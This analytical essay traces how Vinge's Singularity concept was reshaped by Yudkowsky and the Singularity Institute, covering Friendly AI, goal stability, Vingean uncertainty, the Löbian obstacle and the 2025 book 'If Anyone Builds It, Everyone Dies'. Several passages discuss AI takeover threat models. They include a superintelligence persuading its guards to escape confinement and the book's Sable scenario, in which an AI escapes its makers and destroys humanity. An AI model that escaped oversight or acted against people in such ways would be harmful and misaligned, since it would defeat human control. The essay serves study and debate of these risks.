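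Vinge thought the Internet, as a combination of people and machines, might bring about the Singularity before anything else. He also proposed direct links to the brain. A link carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would need an enormous web of electrodes, placed very precisely.

Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be safer, but he admitted that he had been unable to show this. An early reader pointed out that enhanced individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". People have evolved to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one. Vinge's main argument for amplification was therefore that it was easier.

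In late 1996 Yudkowsky also gave priority to enhancing people. By September 1998 he expected AI to come first, and in the *Plan* he made AI the whole strategy. He did not claim that AI was safer, either, and he doubted that it mattered whether a mature mind had begun as a baby human or a baby AI. Both writers largely left safety out of the choice and disagreed about whether human enhancement or AI could be achieved sooner.

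### What Algernon's Law rules out

Algernon's Law, named after the laboratory mouse in *Flowers for Algernon*, was Yudkowsky's theory about why improving people is difficult. His exact wording was only that a "simple major enhancement" is a net evolutionary disadvantage. The human brain expanded quickly and recently, and mutation constantly produces small changes. If a simple change made people far more intelligent without harming their survival or reproduction, it would already have spread, so any simple change that does work must have a drawback.

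The disadvantage is evolutionary, and an individual may be glad to accept it. Yudkowsky believed that the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which would count against a larger brain in evolution but not for someone with plenty to eat. In the essay itself he listed other ways around the Law. Designers can use computers, which evolution could not, and they can combine changes that would each be harmful alone but that compensate for one another. He called the Law a tool for people working on enhancement, compared it to Murphy's Law in engineering, and said that they could get around it, but not by accident.

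His proposed method, *Specialization*, accepts this trade-off. It would stimulate an emotional centre in a child's brain for years, so that the growing brain gave more neurons to one ability and fewer to others. This was not the practical guide using current technology that the essay's subtitle promises. The link between particular emotions and particular abilities was his own hypothesis. He admitted that nobody could predict the side effects, and the only way to find out would have been to experiment on children.

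Yudkowsky still thought amplification was possible despite the Law. In 1998 he wrote that human intelligence "isn't all that hard to enhance", though he marked this as a personal belief that was difficult to prove. The Law rules out easy shortcuts, such as a simple operation with no drawback. That left him with a method that takes most of a childhood, and the delay is a serious objection only if there is a hurry.

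The Law does not apply to most of Vinge's proposals. No mutation could have connected a brain to a workstation, so the absence of such a mutation is not evidence against the connection. Of Vinge's routes to superhumanity, only biological improvement of the brain clearly falls under the Law.

Even there, the argument is shaky. Yudkowsky described the brain as being in evolutionary flux and also at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. If the brain has been changing so recently, evolution may not have had time to try every small change. In June 2002 Yudkowsky told the list that more complex organisms give evolution more ways to make useful changes, and Broderick asked what had happened to Algernon's Law. Yudkowsky replied with a version of the law in which a simple attempted enhancement is only "probably" a disadvantage. That is a sensible warning to anyone who wants to tamper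 with a brain, but it is not enough to decide between two kinds of research.

### The race with nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom. He expected that its military use could wipe out humanity, and possibly all life in the Solar System. "To win, we need to create an AI," he wrote in the *Plan*. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." He set a target of 2010 for completing the AI, but preferred 2005.

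In Appendix A he estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate, nobody made a special effort, and none of the other technologies arrived first and sped things up.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Even chance by 2010 or earlier |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices that join a mind to a computer | 2020 |
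| People enhanced in childhood start to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |

By these figures, AI would come ten years too late. Yudkowsky thought people could close the gap because AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate. Volunteers could share the early work through open-source software, and a whole industry could then take it up, as had happened with the Web. He thought speeding up uploading by thirty years was basically impossible. People enhanced in childhood would also come too late, because they would first have to grow up.

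The dates alone do not favour AI. Devices that join minds to computers have the same date as AI, and more rational adults come five years earlier, although they might not be superhuman. Yudkowsky's case for AI therefore depends on its being easier to speed up, and he had little evidence for that. He called the creation of a mind "the hardest solvable intellectual task in existence" and regarded Eurisko as the only real attempt at it. Nobody can estimate with much confidence how far money and volunteers will speed up something that nobody has done. Vinge could at least point to networks and interfaces that companies were already improving for their own reasons.

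Yudkowsky had a better argument about what an AI could do once it existed. In "Singularity Analysis", he imagined combining the world chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the computer that beat him in 1997. This Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and have a million moves examined in a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with every human ability would also have a computer's speed, and so would already be well beyond the human level. But Vinge had proposed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments because he expected the same benefit. The example supports combining human judgement with machine calculation, which people can try to do either by giving computers human abilities or by giving humans the use of computers. AI's particular advantage is that it can rewrite its own program far more easily than an enhanced person could alter a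 brain.

His fear of nanotechnology was also less specific than his dates. He believed that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. He expected powerful organisations to rush to put nanotechnology to military use and then turn to blackmail or attack. But he admitted that he had trouble picturing the descent into chaos in detail and could find no account of what nanotechnology would be able to do at each stage.

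The danger that made Yudkowsky hurry did not arrive when he expected, and 2010 passed without nanotechnological weapons or a seed AI. But AI has since advanced far faster than brain interfaces or surgical enhancement, so he was right about which of these technologies people could accelerate.

Yudkowsky also planned for nanotechnology arriving before AI. He proposed that some people survive in space stations, and that programmers design an AI in advance to run on the much more powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. He returned to intelligence amplification as an emergency measure if that failed. Doctors could attach tiny devices to the neurons of a human brain, in the hope of creating someone able to finish the AI. But he recognized that devices safe enough to work inside a brain would probably arrive after nanotechnological weapons did.

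A much later LessWrong post, *overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, argues for the opposite order. It holds that far more capable people should come first, because people now alive cannot work out how to make an AI that leads to a humane universe. Its goal is many people with intelligence seven standard deviations above average. That is about one person in a trillion, so there is probably no such person alive today.

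This disagreement is more about how much an AI's makers must decide beforehand than about which route is faster. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next", so its makers only had to be clever enough to start it. If they also have to decide beforehand what the AI should want, it could be worth waiting for cleverer makers.

### Choosing the initial conditions

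Vinge thought people could not prevent the Singularity, but he noted that they would be the ones to start it. He reasoned that even the largest avalanche begins with something small, so people might be able to start the Singularity in a less harmful way. He added that, as with avalanches, the right nudge might not be clear.

As a matter of strategy, Yudkowsky took up this option with more energy than any of the others. He called the art of choosing between possible futures *navigation*. In its simplest form, Yudkowsky explained, a person multiplies the probability of each future by its value and adds up the results for each action. In his example, one action gives a 50% chance of a Singularity and a 30% chance of a nanotechnological war, while another gives 45% and 20%. If S is the good a Singularity would do and W the harm of a war, the two actions are worth

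0.5S − 0.3W and 0.45S − 0.2W

The more cautious action is better whenever W is more than half of S, so anyone who uses this method must sometimes accept a smaller chance of a Singularity in return for safety.

The same arithmetic can test his preference for speed. Suppose, for illustration, that hurrying raises the chance of reaching the Singularity before a disaster from 40% to 60%, but lowers the chance that it then goes well for people from 90% to 50%. The overall chance of a good result falls from 36% to 30%. Yudkowsky wrote that people were in no position to be "picky, at all," about what kind of Singularity they got. That is reasonable if haste makes little difference to how a Singularity turns out, but he had not shown this.

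Yudkowsky was much less willing to choose an AI's values. When Bostrom proposed in December 1998 to build strong moral drives into superintelligences, Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". Bostrom explained that he wanted to select their values wisely, not coerce them. If they had no wish to hurt anyone, they would need no coercion, just as a society in which nobody wants to commit crimes needs no police. Billy Brown, another list member, replied on 9 December that this might work in a static system, but that nobody knew how to build a transhuman AI and people could only make something that might evolve into one. This difficulty is real, but it applies equally to anything Yudkowsky hoped to teach his own AI.

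Yudkowsky preferred giving an AI reasons to imposing goals on it. In February 1999 he distinguished goals that programmers impose at start-up, and then have to enforce with special code, from interim goals that they explain. For example, they could explain that an AI may shut itself down if it makes a mistake while altering its own code, but may cause unlimited catastrophe if it makes one while altering its goals. An AI that understands this should be very careful with its goals. The following month he quoted from an unpublished part of "Coding", where one of the facts for the AI to know is that a human needs to look over any tampering with its goal system.

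These are initial conditions in Vinge's sense, since programmers would still decide what the AI believed at the start. But Yudkowsky expected the caution to last only until the AI became superintelligent, when he thought "fallibility is no longer an issue". People would therefore lose their influence over its goals just when the dangers Vinge described would begin.

Vinge did not say who should choose the conditions. Yudkowsky thought the deepest questions about the Singularity were engineering questions, and did not want the Institute's board, a government or even a vote of the whole planet to settle them. He preferred to leave them to the engineers who would decide such questions if less were at stake. He had some reason to fear political interference, but giving engineers the decision is itself a political choice when the result affects everyone. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which Yudkowsky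 wrote in 2001, described the design features that would produce a benevolent AI, so by then he, too, was looking for the right conditions to set, inside the AI itself.

### Humans as their own successors

Near the end of the essay, Vinge asks what people would want if they could tailor the Singularity to their most extravagant hopes. He answers that humans would become their own successors, and that knowledge of their roots would temper whatever injustice occurred. Anyone who chose to stay unaltered would be treated kindly. People could live for as long as they could make the universe last.

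Vinge sees a problem even with this. A mind that never grows ends up repeating itself like a tape loop, and one that does grow may eventually feel it has little in common with the person it once was. He is not entirely discouraged, because he thinks knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost, but he cannot promise that individuals will survive in the sense most people care about.

Yudkowsky gave up on the human route in September 1998, when he told Finney that "we will not actually be the Singularity". He still hoped that an AI might raise people to its level afterwards. In the *Plan*, he wrote that most supporters would want to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, and that a widespread war that killed billions would probably count as at least a partial failure.

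One of Yudkowsky's Zone Barriers, the *Archive*, bears on Vinge's problem. Yudkowsky supposed that beyond a certain level of superintelligence, nothing would remain of the old personality. But with unlimited computing power, a superintelligence could keep earlier versions running, from the original person up to the most intelligent version that still had the same personality. He thought this was probably the most enjoyable outcome from a human point of view, but gave it a low probability. The archived people would keep their feeling for who they were because they would have stopped growing, but in time they would turn into Vinge's repeating tape loops.

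### Unease and haste

Vinge wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable if the Singularity were a thousand years away instead of twenty. Yudkowsky wanted it within ten years, or five if possible. In the *Plan*, he compared humanity's situation to a game in which players who only try to avoid losing for one more day will eventually lose, and he argued that somebody had to be trying to win.

Some of this reflects the different temperaments of a professor in his late forties and a man of twenty, but they also disagreed about whether the Singularity might never happen. The obstacles Vinge discussed in 1993 were technical, such as hardware that stops improving. He thought nothing would stop the Singularity if those did not, so he had no reason to rush and no way to delay it. Yudkowsky thought a war could permanently prevent a Singularity by destroying all intelligent life in the Solar System,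 so on his view each year of delay added to the risk.

By 2000, fear had become a large part of why Yudkowsky wanted to hurry. In 1996 he had wanted speed so that greater minds could discover what is worth doing, a reason to hurry even in a world without weapons. Like Vinge, he would have welcomed more time. He says in the *Plan* that he would be "overjoyed" to have until 2020, but he did not believe he had that long.

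| Vinge's option or danger | Vinge's view in 1993 | Yudkowsky's view, with dates | Verdict on Vinge's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning the technology | Fails, because someone else will develop it | Would probably fail, and supporters should oppose or evade it (1999–2000) | Accepted |
| Physical confinement | Impractical against a much faster mind | A superintelligence could persuade its guards, and rivals would skip the precaution (November 1999) | Accepted, partly for other reasons |
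| Built-in rules | Safe rules weaken an AI, so competition favours AIs without them | Rules backfire (1996) or break down (1998); Vinge's reason added in November 1999 | Accepted for other reasons |
| Extinction | Possible | Possible, with no idea how likely (1998) | Accepted from 1998 |
| Subordination | Possibly worse than extinction | Missing from his list of outcomes (1998) | Not addressed |
| Good's Meta-Golden Rule | A hopeful idea with no clear payoff | Nearest idea is the Mortal/Singularity Compact, at low probability (1998) | Not addressed |
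| Intelligence amplification | Probably much easier than AI, but not clearly safer | First priority in 1996; too slow by 1998; a fallback in the *Plan* | Accepted, then resisted |
| Choosing the initial conditions | Possible, but the right nudge is unclear | Pursued as strategy (1999–2000); opposed building values into an AI (1998–1999) | Accepted for strategy, resisted for an AI's values |
| Humans as their own successors | The best people can ask for | AI will come first (1998); raising people afterwards remains a hope | Resisted as a route, left open as an outcome |

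## How the Singularity Institute narrowed the claim

If people cannot foresee what greater minds will do, forecasters have to stop when those minds appear, but people who want to create them can carry on because their work comes earlier. Yudkowsky was organising such people by March 1999, when he launched the Singularitarian mailing list. He wrote in its charter, preserved in *LIST*, that members would pool their time, brains, influence and money for "the common goal of reaching the Singularity". At first, members learned very little from the project about what would come afterwards. Within two years Yudkowsky needed to know more, because he had begun to design the goals of the first greater mind.

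### A goal defined by power

Yudkowsky called "The Plan to Singularity" an "interventionist timeline", meaning that he was describing how to change the future, not predicting it. He thought futurists cared too much about how probable each future was, and that someone trying to steer the future should instead ask how much an action would change those probabilities.

This makes bad forecasts less harmful. Suppose a project would make a nanotechnological war five percentage points less likely and a Singularity five points more likely. If S is the value of a future with a Singularity and W the value of one with a war, the project is worth

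0.05 × (S − W)

whether the chance of war falls from 30% to 25% or from 70% to 65%. The starting probability drops out, but the value of a Singularity does not, and that value depends on what happens beyond Vinge's horizon. Yudkowsky did not need an exact figure, because he thought that getting the relative quantities right to within an order of magnitude was enough for clear advice. He did have to believe that a Singularity was better than a war, and this is already a judgement about what greater minds will do.

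He left that judgement out of the goal he had added to the "old definition" of the Singularity. The goal was a transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step, whatever it chose to do with that power. He defined failure as an event that sterilises Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System. On a literal reading, a superintelligence that killed everyone but survived would meet the goal and avoid the failure, since some intelligent life would remain.

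Yudkowsky was willing to accept something close to this. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, he considered a "Shiva-Singularity", in which any superintelligence would certainly exterminate humanity. He found it much less attractive than a Singularity that people survived, but thought all of humanity might still share it as a goal, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a war.

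### The horizon becomes optional

An older definition of "Singularitarian", not Yudkowsky's own, covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in history. In the *Principles*, he reserved the word for people who act to make one more likely. One Singularitarian might expect an economic boom that ends poverty, while another might expect machines to turn the whole planet into tiny computers. A third might believe in "the Event Horizon simple", the view that there is no point in predicting what lies beyond the singularity, since a dog, a Neanderthal or a nineteenth-century human could not have predicted it. This was Vinge's central claim, and it was now one of several views a Singularitarian could hold. Yudkowsky thought they should all divide their efforts in about the same way.

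That is reasonable for raising money or recruiting programmers, but not for designing an AI. People have a reason to work on a superintelligence's motives only if they think something can be known about how it will behave. If they think they can know a little, and that their choices affect the result, they should perhaps work on nothing else.

Yudkowsky reaches this problem in the commonly available copy of the *Principles*. He first dated the document 1 January 2000 but revised it on 19 April 2001, the day after he released a draft of "Creating Friendly AI". One passage mentions "the invention of Friendly AI", so it probably comes from a revision. In it, he says he had once been sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical, and he still considered this probably true. He had also been sure that people could understand a superintelligence's ethics as kindness and love, but he now marked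 that "unknown".

He was still interested in the horizon himself. In the same document he quotes page 47 of *True Names* again and says it captures "the final heart of the Singularity" for him. He also applied the idea to AI design. He thought that virtually everyone in history, including his past selves, would have got the deepest questions wrong. He therefore thought an AI should equal or exceed human ability in philosophy, and that programmers should not just give it their favourite kind of altruism.

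### What the Institute told newcomers

Yudkowsky kept closer to Vinge's definition when he wrote for people outside the movement. In his March 2000 letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, which *Re* reproduces, he insisted that "Singularity" properly refers to minds above the human level and to the failure of forecasting they cause. Two months earlier, he had told his supporters that greater-than-human intelligence was only the old definition.

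The Institute put the project first when it described itself. When Yudkowsky announced its tax-exempt status, he said its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first transhuman AI. The plan to teach the AI is significant because teaching it would be useful only if it still acted on some of the lessons later.

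By April 2004 the Institute's introduction for newcomers combined the limit on prediction, runaway intelligence and the Institute's own project in one passage, which is quoted in a blog post by Nova (2004), *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*. The Institute compared the Singularity to the centre of a black hole, where current physics breaks down, and said that "our model of the future breaks down" in the same way once it contains smarter-than-human minds. It then added Good's idea that the first such minds can create still smarter ones, and described itself as a non-profit organisation "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

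A reader could reasonably ask why an organisation would try to bring about something that no model can describe. In 1996 Yudkowsky would have answered that greater-than-human minds would be ethical. By 2004 the Institute's answer was that programmers could make them ethical, an argument Yudkowsky had set out at length in 2001.

### Designing what nobody can follow

In "Creating Friendly AI", Yudkowsky finally put a condition on the AI's behavior, using "Friendly AI" for systems whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. The term covered any AI able to make plans in the real world, including far more advanced ones. Programmers can aim for beneficial behavior only if they can foresee something about how a superintelligence will act. Otherwise, no design would be more likely than another to turn out well.

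Yudkowsky thought it was possible to foresee how a mind would treat its own goals. In a list of common questions, he asks how to keep a self-modifying AI from modifying its goal system, and answers, "You don't!" Gandhi was free to become evil but never wanted to, because he cared about people and an evil Gandhi would have hurt them. A Friendly AI would likewise use its existing goals to judge any change to them, and would reject a change that made it harmful.

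In 1998, Yudkowsky had expected repeated redesign to wear away any goal that programmers had simply put into an AI. He now argued nearly the reverse, that a well-designed AI would use its intelligence to protect its goals. If he was right, people could know that the AI's goals would last even though they could never follow its thoughts.

But Gandhi knows what he would be giving up, whereas an AI that misjudged the effects of a change could lose a goal while trying to keep it. Yudkowsky tried to guard against such errors, but he admitted he was not sure any programming or training would create lasting structures if the AI was stupid enough when its rapid improvement began.

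He also distinguished between trying to give an AI the right decisions, the ability to learn them, and the wish to learn them. He thought only the third was unique to Friendly AI, since any capable AI has to acquire and correct knowledge. Vinge's horizon helps explain why Yudkowsky emphasized this wish so much. Nobody can list the decisions a superintelligence will face, but an AI that wants to decide well might do so in situations its makers never imagined.

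Yudkowsky dealt with the remaining uncertainty as a bridge engineer would. To estimate the income from a toll bridge cautiously, one assumes that half the expected number of drivers will use it. To design the bridge cautiously, one assumes that ten times the expected number will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He drew up similar contrasts for AI:

| | Cautious assumption for a forecaster | Cautious assumption for a designer |
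|---|---|---|
| Time from takeoff to greater-than-human AI | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| Power | The AI has to cooperate with people to survive | The AI has its own advanced nanotechnology |
| Mistakes | Someone can always pull the plug | The first version must contain no fatal error |

Yudkowsky also told designers to assume that they had made fundamental philosophical errors. He defended this emphasis on extreme cases with rough arithmetic. An AI that controlled traffic might endanger a few million people, while one with nanotechnology could affect everyone. The world then had about six billion people, and 0.1% of that is six million, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the more powerful AI deserves as much weight as the certainty of the traffic AI.

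This is a sensible way to work when forecasts are poor, but it requires knowing what kind of stress to expect. An engineer who overbuilds a bridge knows that traffic will press down on it. Vinge's original worry was that people would be unable to imagine the possibilities, so they could not know what to add a safety margin against.

Near the end, Yudkowsky conceded that there is "a core of unknowability at the center of the Singularity", and he warned readers not to forget the horizon while absorbed in the details of Friendliness. A superintelligence might meet philosophical crises that people cannot anticipate, just as Socrates could not have anticipated the NASDAQ stock exchange. Yudkowsky thought the human position might be more like a dog's than like Socrates's.

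Yudkowsky still held that people cannot predict the problems greater minds will face or the answers they will find, but he no longer applied this limit to the mind that people send to face those problems, which he said would be "something humanly understandable" at the start. He described this mind as a messenger sent ahead to find humanity's destiny, not as a predictable tool. He asked only that it be able to build a happier future if anyone or anything could.

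Yudkowsky also gave up his rule against discussing life after the Singularity. In the "Sysop Scenario", a Friendly superintelligence becomes something like an operating system for all the matter in human space. Killing, harming or altering people without their permission would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics, but people would otherwise be free. Yudkowsky called the scenario a side issue and only one possible outcome, but in 1996 he had considered such discussion futile. He could now say a good deal about what a superintelligence might do because he had assumed what it wanted.

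### Three schools

On 30 September 2007, Yudkowsky separated Vinge's claim from his own in a post on the Institute's blog (MIRI, 2007). He divided discussion of the Singularity into three schools and gave each a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim" (Yudkowsky, 2007).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
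| Event Horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Predicting such a mind takes at least equal intelligence, so the future is "absolutely unpredictable" | Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one other of similar size, until a superintelligence emerges | Good and Yudkowsky |

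He argued that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the year 2099 tries to outguess a greater mind, which the strong Event Horizon claim rules out. That person also ignores the likelihood that such an AI would speed up progress.

Yudkowsky did not give an example of the conflict between his own school and Vinge's, but his prediction about the intelligence explosion provides one. He predicted that it would continue until it produced minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones. This is a forecast about what greater-than-human minds will do, and he could not make it if the future after their arrival were "absolutely unpredictable".

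To illustrate the Event Horizon, he wrote that anyone who wants to know where Deep Blue will move must play chess at Deep Blue's level. He did not endorse the conclusion that the whole future is therefore unpredictable, and he listed only Vinge as an advocate.

This was unfair to Vinge in two ways. In 1998 Vinge had settled for the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", which is nearer to the core claim than to the strong one. He had also considered the word "horizon" that year and preferred "singularity" for people who stayed as they were. Yudkowsky named Vinge's idea as the original meaning of "singularity", but the version he described was easier to reject than Vinge's own.

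People soon attached the label to Vinge's text. *FAI FAQ draft*, an explanation of the Singularity for newcomers, says that Vinge (1993) called the arrival of machine superintelligence an "event horizon". A commenter pointed out that the essay mentions neither black holes nor event horizons, and asked whether the comparison came from another work. Vinge had used a black hole in *Omni* ten years before the essay, but he compared the future to its centre, not its event horizon. Another commenter observed that physicists can predict what happens to something crossing an event horizon, and that their theories fail only near the singularity. LessWrong also credits Vinge with the argument that a predictor must be as smart as the mind it predicts, and adds that the site mostly uses "Singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion.

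Yudkowsky eventually dropped the word "Singularity". He wrote on his personal website that it had meant something much narrower when he co-founded the Institute and had since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He told readers to forget it and think about Good's intelligence explosion. On the same page he dismissed everything he had written up to 2002, which includes "Staring", the *Plan* and "Creating Friendly AI". Although he had discarded the old designs, he still believed that a mind able to rewrite itself will tend to keep its goals. A few lines before the dismissal, he had reused his example from 2001 in a new form, where Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people.

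### Predicting the win but not the moves

Yudkowsky returned to the chess example in a series of blog posts in October 2008, this time with an answer to the strong Event Horizon claim. He argued that a weaker player can predict who will probably win without knowing where the stronger player will move. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can predict that they will get there even though he can't predict any of the turns.

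Yudkowsky later used the term *Vingean uncertainty* for an observer's state of mind when predicting a more capable mind. As that mind becomes more capable, the observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their outcome.

The rating system used in chess shows how large the difference can be. Under the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a player who is rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

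E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 400 points, this is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

A score of 0.91 means a less than 91% chance of winning, because some games end in draws. If there were no draws, a player with a 400-point advantage would win a best-of-five match more than 99% of the time. If the weaker player could guess each of the opponent's moves correctly half the time, which is generous, the chance of guessing 40 moves in a row would be one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. So someone can be nearly certain who will win the match and still have almost no chance of predicting every move of a game.

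Uncertainty about a strong player's moves also differs from uncertainty about dice. Suppose an observer gives each of Kasparov's possible moves a probability, and these estimates are right on average. Someone else then plays by rolling dice weighted to match them. The observer is exactly as unsure about the dice player's next move as about Kasparov's, but should expect Kasparov to win and the dice player to blunder and lose. This is because the observer knows that Kasparov chooses his moves to lead to checkmate, which the probabilities for single moves leave out.

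The strong Event Horizon claim therefore fails as an argument. Predicting every move takes as much skill as the player has, but that doesn't imply the result is unpredictable. Vinge's milder claim survives, because a spectator who correctly predicts the winner may still not understand the game.

However, chess is an unusually easy case. Elo ratings summarise games people have already played under fixed rules, and nobody has such a record for minds far above the human level. Greater ability also matters only in games where better play can change the result. A child who knows noughts and crosses can force a draw against any opponent, no matter how intelligent.

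The distinction also raised a mathematical problem for the Institute. An AI that designs a more intelligent successor is in the weaker player's position. It cannot check everything the successor will do, so it has to trust the successor on general grounds. Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

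Suppose the successor acts only after proving that an action is safe. Its designer would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever it proves is true.
3. Its actions will therefore be safe.

If the designer and its successor use the same system of proof, step 2 requires the system to prove that whatever it proves is true, which no consistent system can do. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. The designer can avoid the contradiction by giving the successor a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. So it is hard to prove, in a simple formal setting, even the modest prediction that a better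 mind with the same goal will serve that goal well.

### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky's best-known use of the distinction is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They open by distinguishing "hard calls" from "easy calls" about the future. For example, it is easy to predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will end up.

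In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider it easy to predict that humanity would lose to a superintelligence, but hard to predict when one will arrive or how it would win. They compare people facing one to Aztecs who see a European ship for the first time and cannot guess that the strangers have guns. The middle part of the book tells the story of an AI called Sable that escapes its makers and eventually wipes out humanity, but they present this as one way it could happen, not as a forecast.

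The ice cube and the chess match illustrate different kinds of prediction. Molecules have no aims, and ice melts in hot water because melted arrangements vastly outnumber frozen ones. A strong chess player wins by steering towards one of the few outcomes that count as winning. Yudkowsky and Soares need both kinds of prediction. They argue that nearly all the things an AI might want leave no place for people, which is like predicting that the ice will melt, and that a superintelligence would get what it wanted, which is like predicting that the stronger player will win.

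### Which game is it playing?

Someone who predicts a win has to know what counts as winning. In losing chess, a variant of chess, a player wins by giving away every piece. An observer who knows that one player is much stronger, but not whether they are playing chess or losing chess, cannot say whether that player will finish with most of the pieces or none. Similarly, someone who predicts that a superintelligence will get what it wants cannot say what will happen without knowing what it wants.

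Ordinary chess also guarantees that one player's win is the other's loss, but the interests of people and a greater mind need not conflict in this way. For example, someone who hires a much better lawyer hopes the lawyer will succeed, but can't predict how any better than the lawyer's opponents can.

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected programmers to know an AI's goal because they would design it. Deep Blue's makers could not foresee its moves, but they knew its goal because they had programmed it to look for a win. Companies now train AI systems on enormous quantities of data instead of writing their goals line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the results of this training are hard to foresee. They point out that natural selection favoured ancestors who found enough energy to survive and reproduce, yet people now enjoy artificial sweeteners that provide almost none. On this view, the makers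 of a superintelligence would not know its goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to show that people would lose to a superintelligence with almost any goal. They argue in the book that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, including what people need, and that a superintelligence would also have reason to stop people from building a rival. In 1998 Yudkowsky had written that he did not have the vaguest idea whether superintelligences would need resources or value people. In the book, he and Soares argue that they would need resources and would not value people. The forecast that everyone will die depends on these two claims as much as on the AI's greater ability.

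Critics can accept that a superintelligence would win any contest and still dispute the second answer. Training does not pick goals at random, and systems that learn from human writing might acquire some concern for people. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that even a very slight concern could be enough for a superintelligence to keep people alive, because doing so would take so few of its resources. Yudkowsky's Mortal/Singularity Compact had relied on much the same idea.

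Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that being able to give something up easily is not a reason to give it. Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman then worth about $170 billion, is $77, but Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who asks. This shows that people could not count on a superintelligence to be generous merely because it was rich, but not that it would care about them less than Christiano's argument requires. Some billionaires do give money to strangers, and knowing what they value helps predict which ones will.
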